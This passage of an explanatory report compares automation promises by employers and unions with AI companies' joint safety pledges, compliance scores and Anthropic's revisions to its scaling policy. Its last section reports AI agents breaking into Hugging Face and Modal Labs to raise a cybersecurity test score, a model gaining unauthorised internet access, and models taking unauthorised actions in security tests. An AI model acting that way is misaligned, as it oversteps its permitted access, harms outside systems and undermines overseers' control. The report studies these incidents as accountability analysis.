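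The two sides also compare Amazon with different groups of employers. The coalition calculated that serious injuries, meaning those that lead to time off or light duty, were almost twice as common in Amazon's warehouses in 2024 as in all other companies' warehouses (5.9 per 100 workers against 3.0). Amazon has compared itself with the official average for warehouses with more than 1,000 employees. Its own sites account for 79% of employment in that group, so the average largely reflects Amazon's own injury rate. The unions behind the coalition are not neutral, because they want to organise Amazon's workers, but their method is better on this point.

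Amazon credits robots such as Proteus, which moves heavy carts, with part of the improvement. Its figures do not separate the effect of robots from that of training, inspections or redesigned workstations.

### Foxconn, JD.com and Klarna

Other employers have publicly promised much more automation than Amazon has. In 2011 Terry Gou, the founder of Foxconn, which assembles iPhones and other electronics, said the company would go from about 10,000 robots to a million within three years. By late 2016, two years after the deadline, it had installed about 40,000, or 4% of the target. Phones have small, flexible parts and designs that change every year, so human hands suited the work better than the robots of that time. Foxconn missed its target, but workers who concluded that their jobs were safe could have been badly wrong. In 2016 a local official said that one Foxconn factory in Kunshan, near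 Shanghai, had cut its workforce from 110,000 to 50,000 after introducing robots.

JD.com is a Chinese online retailer that employs its own couriers. In 2018 its founder, Richard Liu, said he hoped to run the company one day with no human workers, and predicted that it would have fewer than 80,000 employees within a decade, about half the number it then had. Instead, its sales grew and it kept hiring people to deliver parcels, and by the end of 2023 it had more than 500,000 employees. JD.com would have to shed most of its staff by 2028 for the prediction to come true.

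Liu had also promised never to dismiss his "brothers", as he calls his staff. In April 2019, as the company cut jobs, he wrote that "slackers are not my brothers". This narrowed the promise, since Liu decides who counts as a slacker. The company was struggling with slow growth and high costs that year, so the threat to jobs came from its finances rather than from robots. In October 2025, JD.com's logistics arm announced a new target of buying 3 million robots, 1 million autonomous vehicles and 100,000 drones within five years.

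The Swedish payments company Klarna is well known for an apparent reversal. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

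Klarna kept the assistant, though many commentators took the episode as proof that the automation had failed. By late 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents. Klarna's total workforce fell from about 5,500 in 2022 to about 2,900 in 2025, mostly because it stopped replacing people who left. The company had overestimated how many customers would be content without talking to a person, but it had correctly forecast a much smaller workforce. Siemiatkowski had been open about relying on attrition, so Klarna's staff had better warning than the applicants at Stone Mountain.

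### Limits in labour contracts

Dockworkers and delivery drivers have obtained written limits on automation by bargaining for them, and their unions can enforce the terms.

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, struck for three days in October 2024. Automation was the last major issue the union settled with the United States Maritime Alliance, which represents shipping lines and port employers. Union members ratified the resulting contract in February 2025, and it runs until 30 September 2030.

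The contract continues an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, defined as machinery "devoid of human interaction". The ban doesn't cover semi-automated equipment, such as a crane that stacks containers by itself but needs a person at a screen for some of its moves. Employers may introduce such equipment after a joint process with the union on staffing. According to press accounts of the deal, they must also add at least one dockworker for each new semi-automated crane. This protects some jobs, but it doesn't guarantee that a terminal will need as many people in total as it did with older machines.

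The union or the employers can take a dispute to joint committees and then to arbitration, and the union can also apply pressure outside those procedures. In June 2024, under the previous contract, it called off national talks because APM Terminals was using a system at the port of Mobile, Alabama, that processed trucks at the gate without union labour. APM said it was complying with the contract. The dispute was over a gate system rather than a robotic crane, which shows how much a ban of this kind depends on what counts as equipment.

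Unions do not always bargain for a ban on automation. West Coast dockworkers accepted in 2008 that employers could automate terminals, and employers have since automated several at Los Angeles and Long Beach. East Coast employers had access to much the same technology, so the contracts probably explain part of the difference in automation between the coasts.

The contract between the Teamsters union and the delivery company UPS, which runs from August 2023 to July 2028, is weaker on this point. It does not ban driverless vehicles or drones, but UPS must notify the union and bargain over the effects before using them to carry packages. If new technology replaces or changes union members' work, any new work it creates must go to union members. These terms commit UPS to a process more than they limit automation, but the union can pursue a breach through the contract's grievance procedure. UPS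 also agreed to create 7,500 full-time jobs and fill 22,500 open positions.

UPS nevertheless cut about 48,000 jobs in 2025, most of them in operations. In January 2026 it announced up to 30,000 more cuts for that year, which it expected to make through attrition and voluntary buyouts. It attributed the cuts largely to its decision to deliver fewer packages for Amazon, and it was closing buildings and automating others at the same time. A clause about drones and driverless trucks does little to protect drivers' jobs when the company chooses to deliver fewer packages.

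In February 2026 the Teamsters sued UPS over the buyouts. The union argued that UPS had bypassed it by making offers directly to drivers and was eliminating union jobs after agreeing to create more. UPS defended the buyouts as voluntary.

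## Checking the record on AI safety: joint pledges and their scores

Unlike the dockworkers' contract, the safety pledges that AI companies have made together since 2023 have no arbitrator, so researchers and campaigners publish scores instead. These scores are easy to misread because some measure what companies disclose, some measure what they write in their policies, and some reflect a panel's opinion of the companies.

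### Four joint pledges

| Pledge | Companies | What they promised | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7 in July, 8 more in September, Apple in 2024 | Eight steps, including testing models, securing them and publishing reports | Deadlines, monitoring, penalties |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | A published safety framework by February 2025 | Common risk thresholds, penalties |
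| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | 6 | Four layers of internal and external checks | Dates (until December), risk thresholds, penalties |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10, plus six governments | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Deadlines, common risk limits |

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) contains the most detailed list of pledges. Companies promised to have testers attack their models, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the files that make up a trained model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and publish a report on each major new model. Finally, they promised to prioritise research on harms to society and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change.

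Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company behind its rivals could have released all its models without having to report on them. The September version covered any model "overall more powerful" than the company's own best. That still exempts a cheaper or faster model that is no more powerful, even if millions of people use it. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

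At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure severe risks and which risks they would consider intolerable. The signatories included Chinese, Korean, Emirati and French developers as well as American ones. The total later rose to 20, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Each company could choose its own thresholds, but the frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

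The September 2026 accord also goes by the name White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intends, both in training and in use. They should also ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
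2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers.

The findings go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes publishing them. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An auditor can only check controls against some standard, and the accord leaves the signatories to work out standards at regular meetings. People at the signing disagreed about how much the accord settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser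 David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

The Paris Call followed on 9 November. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the governments of France and Canada signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The words "where appropriate" let each company decide when outside testing is needed, so it would be hard to show that any of them had broken that promise.

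Both 2026 pledges are too recent to have a record. The 2023 and 2024 pledges do have one.

### How 16 companies scored on the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

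The average score was 52% in the version Wang and colleagues published in October 2025. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average score of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The commitment is one of the more important ones because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

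The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against about 40% for the other ten companies. Two explanations for this gap are more likely than the idea that joining an industry body makes companies keep their promises. First, the members are among the largest developers of frontier models, and the White House wrote its commitments with such companies in mind. Palantir and Salesforce had less reason to publish a policy on protecting frontier model weights. Second, membership directly helped companies earn at least one of the points, because the researchers accepted it as evidence of sharing information about risks.

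Some points are poor evidence that the pledge had any added effect. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies also report this to advertise their models.

Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for a constructive step even when their other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. None of the 16 companies earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

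### Silence or inaction?

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without disclosing it. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored badly.

A zero is more informative for some commitments than for others. A company has a legitimate reason not to describe how it guards its model weights, because the description could help a thief. The 17% average is therefore weak evidence of poor security. Wang and colleagues reply that each weight-security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without harm.

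Half of the companies scored zero on the commitment to offer rewards for reporting flaws, and in this case silence probably does mean inaction. A company that offers such a reward wants people to know about it, since an unadvertised reward attracts no reports.

Vague wording was another problem. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%. Because the researchers awarded about half of all the points, the scorers would have agreed about half the time by chance. If trained readers with a written rubric disagree on a quarter of the decisions, a company's managers can easily persuade themselves that they have complied.

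A company can also score well on a commitment it has met only weakly. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first companies signed, quotes Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, who thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bug bounty programmes that excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models altogether. The White House text allows this on a generous reading, because it lets companies "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs".

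Transformer also found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the White House had listed among the risks to examine. Meta responded that it tested for autonomous hacking, a possible precursor. Under the pledge, companies are to give "significant attention" to each listed risk only "where relevant to the model's capabilities", so a missing test is not a clear breach. OpenAI did test GPT-4o before its release in 2024, but it rushed the testing into one week, according to a *Washington Post* report that Transformer cites. A yes-or-no indicator would not reflect how thorough the testing was.

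These results give a rough count of steps completed, which Responsible Care could not. When an AI company makes a process promise, 52% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that outsiders will find evidence it carried out the step. For the largest developers, the figure is closer to 74%. Undisclosed work would make the true compliance rate higher, while empty points and half-hearted tests would make it lower, and it is hard to know which effect is bigger.

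### Twelve frameworks on paper

The Seoul pledge set a deadline for companies to publish safety frameworks, and twelve had published one when a group of researchers graded the documents. If 20 companies promised a framework, 60% delivered. That is close to the White House result, even though publishing a document takes much less effort than securing a model. The 60% figure slightly overstates compliance because xAI's framework was still a draft at the deadline.

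The researchers graded each framework against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

Those scores are much lower than Wang and colleagues' 52%, but the two studies measured different things. The framework grades reflect what a company has promised to do and how clearly, whereas the White House scores reflect evidence that a company did what it had promised. A company might ignore an excellent framework or be very careful in practice despite a poor one. xAI's honesty threshold, for example, is the kind of numerical limit that a grader of documents would reward, yet xAI broke it within a week.

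Nuclear power is also a demanding comparison for an industry that had only recently begun writing such documents, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. But they calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice in each area from its competitors' existing frameworks, so most companies could have promised much more.

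Framework grades are most useful early in judging a pledge, for deciding whether its wording can be checked at all. The researchers found many commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Reviews of a typical framework will therefore often find commitments that cannot be judged. This matters more as legislators write the frameworks into reporting requirements.

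### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies more broadly. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents, test results and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. It sorted this evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

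The table compares the results with the scores for the White House commitments, which the last five companies did not sign.

| Company | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Score (A = 4.0) | White House commitments, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 80% |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 77% (Google) |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 67% |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Did not sign |
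| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Did not sign |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Did not sign |

The companies rank in nearly the same order on both measures. This is mildly reassuring, but both measures depend heavily on what companies publish, so they could share a bias towards those that publish a lot.

Letter grades make small differences in score look larger. The institute seems to round scores down, since it gave Anthropic's 2.66 a C+ although a B- corresponds to about 2.7. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C in this one, with a score of 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. The numerical score is therefore a useful check on headlines about a company "dropping a grade".

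Critics of the index can object that its grades reflect the judgement and priorities of the experts who award them. The experts could decide how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers therefore can't recalculate a grade or tell whether the panel was divided. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, released all 480 of their decisions with reasons.

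The choice of indicators reflects the institute's priorities too. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's own questionnaire. The panel includes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for warning about the dangers of AI, and Sneha Revanur, who leads a youth group that advocates regulation. An executive who thinks the main danger is falling behind China would choose different indicators and judges.

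This objection is stronger against the absolute grades than against the ranking. A different panel might well give Anthropic a B or a D. But two contentious indicators out of 37 are unlikely to explain the gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33, and the experts had to justify their grades in writing.

A bigger difficulty in assessing pledges is that the index mostly grades good practice, whether or not a company promised it. Mistral's F does not mean that it broke a promise on every point the panel marked down. The index's specific findings are more useful. It reports, for example, that Z.ai has published no safety framework. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments more than two years earlier, under the name Zhipu, so that pledge counts as broken. The index also records that four leading developers weakened their commitments to pause and that several dropped bans on military use.

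### OpenAI's 20% for alignment research

In July 2023, OpenAI made one of the best-known process promises by an individual company. It announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said that over four years it would dedicate to this problem 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

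Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing about six people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more computing power and never came close to giving it 20%. Altman acknowledged in response to Leike's criticism that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". That August he restated the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company".

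OpenAI's original pledge covered a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, though many people remember it as a fifth of all the company's computing power. The difference is large because the company has grown enormously since. If OpenAI later had 20 times as much computing power, the promised amount would be 1% of the total. OpenAI also did not say whether it would provide the computing power evenly over the four years or mostly at the end.

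Altman's version of the pledge left out "secured to date", which on its face makes the promise far larger. It also replaced research on controlling superintelligence with safety work in general, which might include filters for products already on sale. The original announcement had said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so moving the work beyond one team was less of a change than critics suggested.

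It would be fair to call the pledge broken if, by July 2027, OpenAI has used less than a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 on aligning superintelligence. The pledge is coded "cannot be judged" for now because the period has not ended and outsiders have no figures for either quantity. Fortune's report is good evidence that OpenAI treated the team badly in its first ten months, but the company could have given the team too little computing power in those months and still meet the four-year total. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing both figures.

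### Late safety reports

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro tested the White House commitment on public reporting. Google launched the model on 25 March 2025, describing it as its most intelligent yet, and opened it to free users within days. It published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. Critics said the card had too little detail, especially on dangerous capabilities, and Google released a fuller one on 28 April, 34 days after the launch.

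Google said that the first release was "experimental" and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. But anyone with a Google account could use the model, so this was hardly a limited trial to find problems before writing up the results. Google also began charging developers for a preview version in early April, before it had published a card. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaching its Seoul commitments. Google maintained that it was fulfilling them.

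The White House commitment requires reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope" but sets no deadline for them. Google's own description of Gemini 2.5 Pro put it within scope, and the second model card supplied most of what the first lacked, so the pledge counts as kept as worded. But the pledge was of little use to anyone who wanted to read the safety results before using the model, which is when they matter most. Requiring publication by the first day the public could use the model would have closed this gap, and Google would have missed that deadline.

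Other developers have published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI launched its "deep research" tool in early February 2025 and published the safety report about three weeks later. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without one, saying the model was "not a frontier model". That defence fits the commitment's wording if OpenAI already had a more powerful model, as it arguably did. xAI, which never signed the 2023 commitments, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card six weeks later.

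## Checking the record on AI safety: promises to pause or hold back models

An AI developer that publishes a safety report late faces little more than criticism, whereas one that halts work on a model can lose customers and its lead over rivals. In September 2023 Anthropic made the best-known promise to halt, and in February 2026 it withdrew the central part of that promise. Later in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back models several times, although no earlier pledge clearly required them to.

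### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic made its promise, an if-then commitment, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In this kind of commitment, a developer names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, lists the safeguards it requires, and promises to stop if a model reaches the capability before the safeguards are ready. For example, if tests suggested that a model could help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, the developer would need filters that block such requests and enough security to keep thieves from copying the model. Without them, it could not release the model and, under the strictest rules, could not continue training it.

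People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on a rule like this, because it imposes little burden until tests detect a danger. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, recommended the approach in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could give real help to someone building a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic left most of the work of defining ASL-4 and above for later. In version 1.0 of its policy, it committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models, and to repeating its tests at least every three months.

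Anthropic missed some of these requirements in the first year. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In the same update it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

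### Two changes before a release

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It did so as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold that requires them. In the previous eight weeks, it had twice loosened the policy that defines these safeguards.

The first change, on 31 March, removed Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. Without that change, the company would have had to publish its ASL-4 tests by the time it had an ASL-3 model. Anthropic said that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds at each upgrade.

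The second change came on 14 May, eight days before the release. The ASL-3 security standard already did not require protection against the most sophisticated employees working under pressure from a foreign state. Anthropic extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It reasoned that a weapons disaster would probably require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the filters is more likely to give them that access than theft by an employee.

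That argument about risk is sensible, but Anthropic could have made it months earlier. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that a company should not weaken a standard at the last minute to meet it. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the old standard. Both changes count as "revised before it applied", and in both cases the condition was very close to being met.

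Anthropic kept its ASL-3 commitment under the revised terms. According to Anthropic (2026), the need to comply led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible, and it is the best evidence that an if-then commitment has led an AI developer to do something it would not otherwise have done.

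### What version 3.0 removed

A higher threshold in the policy covered models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic still planned to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did. The stricter safeguards for more dangerous models became recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.0 no longer included the company's promise to stop by itself, for as long as necessary, whenever its safeguards fell short.

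The table lists the versions and their main changes.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pause training or delay release if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Less frequent tests; broader safeguard standards in place of detailed lists |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance; new thresholds for weapons and AI research |
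| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No general promise to pause alone; new reports, goals, outside review and commitments that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Confirmation that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power for Anthropic's trust over outside review |
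| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New definition of the threshold for automated AI research; changes to who sees full reports |

Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December 2026, according to Anthropic.

The promise to pause at the higher levels counts as "revised before it applied", because Anthropic had not concluded that any model had reached them. But the February announcement shows that its models were close to those levels. A legislator who had relied on the promise since 2023 could no longer do so at about the time it might have started to matter.

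### What it added

Most of the additions are promises about process. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, describing what its models can do, how dangerous it considers them, and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. It published the first report with the new policy, and the August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), was on schedule.

Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether the risk is acceptable. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. This procedure replaces the rule in version 1.0, which would have settled the decision in advance. The decision-makers may well choose to pause, but they do not have to.

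Outside review is mandatory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that a safety researcher could not judge the conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, see a nearly complete version of the report, and publish their comments. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review at any time. Anthropic must separately hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

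"Highly capable" has a demanding definition in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. If models normally became nine times more powerful in a year, measured by computing power and efficiency together, doubling that speed would make them 81 times more powerful in a year (9 × 9).

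Anthropic clarified in July that the second test depends on how fast AI is actually improving. If progress would otherwise have slowed to half its usual speed and AI researchers restored it to normal, they would have doubled its speed without meeting the threshold. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect runaway acceleration. The clarification still makes the threshold for mandatory review harder to reach.

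Anthropic also began publishing a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals and "not hard commitments". It has met several so far. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that on 6 October 2026, nearly three months before the target date, it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, a result it graded itself. The goal was for the system to match everything that participants in its bug bounty programme could find, and Anthropic had expressed only "moderate confidence" of success.

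### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine in February that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He thought unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. In the policy, Anthropic called this a collective action problem, arguing that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, they let the careless ones set the pace and lose the ability to study the newest models.

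Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. Its tests had been less decisive than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but passing did not show that they were dangerous. It had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but more powerful models were available before such studies finished. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but most had not.

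The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers the highest of its five security levels for AI models "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic wrote that it could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

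Karnofsky, writing on the forum LessWrong, said he had pushed for the change for about a year. He thought some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work. He pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when rivals did not follow similar rules. But he accepted that people had easily formed the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast", like Ulysses, and that the company was responsible for this.

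Critics replied that Anthropic's staff had encouraged people to treat the policy as binding. In October 2023, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, published the essay *RSPs are pauses done right*. Engineers may have joined Anthropic, and legislators may have felt less urgency, because they believed the company would stop if it had to.

The text partly supports Karnofsky. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, provided it publicly acknowledged the overall risk. But in 2026 Anthropic removed the general rule instead of invoking this exception. It acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen".

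The appeal to impossibility is also awkward because the 2023 policy would have required Anthropic to stop if nobody knew how to protect a model adequately. This was one of the cases in which the promise would have mattered most. Rivalry was also foreseeable, since OpenAI and Google were already competing with Anthropic in 2023. The slow pace of regulation is a better excuse, because the company had openly counted on governments to help with the higher levels.

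Zvi Mowshowitz took a position between the two sides. He thanked Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promise, but argued that it had still broken a promise people had relied on. Openly revising a promise is clearly better than silently breaking a rule, as xAI did with its honesty threshold, but it doesn't compensate anyone who acted on the original promise.

### Clauses about competitors

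Version 3.0 did not remove every promise to delay. An appendix, which is almost unchanged in version 3.4, sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it loses its lead.
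- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches their precautions.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it will not necessarily delay anything.

These promises do not cover the most likely situation. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors have highly capable models, and one of the competitors is not careful. Anthropic then has no obligation to delay, because it is not alone in the lead and not all of its competitors are careful. A comfortable lead is also rare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

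Other developers have linked their limits to rivals' behaviour in different ways. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, lists conditions for halting development among the features that companies' policies share. The table compares Anthropic's policy with the 2025 wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework. The AI Safety Index recorded a weakening of pause commitments, so anyone relying on one of these clauses should check the version in force.

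| Company and date of wording | When it would hold back | How rivals affect the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It delays highly capable models in two of the situations above | Their conduct decides whether the commitment applies at all |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It halts development at a "critical" level of capability until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
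| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It delays general release of a model at a critical capability level until a company body accepts the case for its safety | Google presents its security levels as recommendations for the whole field |
| Meta, February 2025 | It stops development if a model poses a "critical" risk that Meta cannot reduce | Meta counts a risk only if its model would "uniquely" enable the attack |

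OpenAI's clause was stricter than Anthropic's appendix in one important respect, because it set a limit by default. OpenAI could relax that limit only if it confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, and kept its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic has no obligation to delay unless the evidence about its competitors is strong.

Meta's wording was the easiest to overlook because it did not mention competitors. If another company's model already enabled an attack, Meta's model would not enable it "uniquely". One careless release by another company could therefore have removed Meta's limit without Meta deciding or announcing anything.

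### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic held models back in 2026. In the table, "pretraining" is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data, and "reinforcement learning" is a later stage that rewards it for completing tasks well.

| Restraint | Trigger | Did an earlier pledge require it? | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer | Unauthorised actions by its models during security tests | No | About 150 engineers moved to security and related work; a pause in new product features |
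| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August | Its agents' breach of Hugging Face | No clear requirement | Two weeks of that training |
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | No clear requirement | 11 days of work on those models |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January | Its own decision to require better security and alignment | No | At least six weeks; more than 100 technical staff moved |
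| Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models, as announced on 30 November | Concern that its safeguards were not keeping up | Not explicitly | Later sales of new models |
| Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research | Its proposal for a legal speed limit | No | Two weeks without its best research tool, for each such model |

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by the end of July, Altman had said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Pauses followed in August and September. OpenAI described the September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) and reported that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Its 2025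 framework had tied a halt in development to a critical level of capability, not to a security breach.

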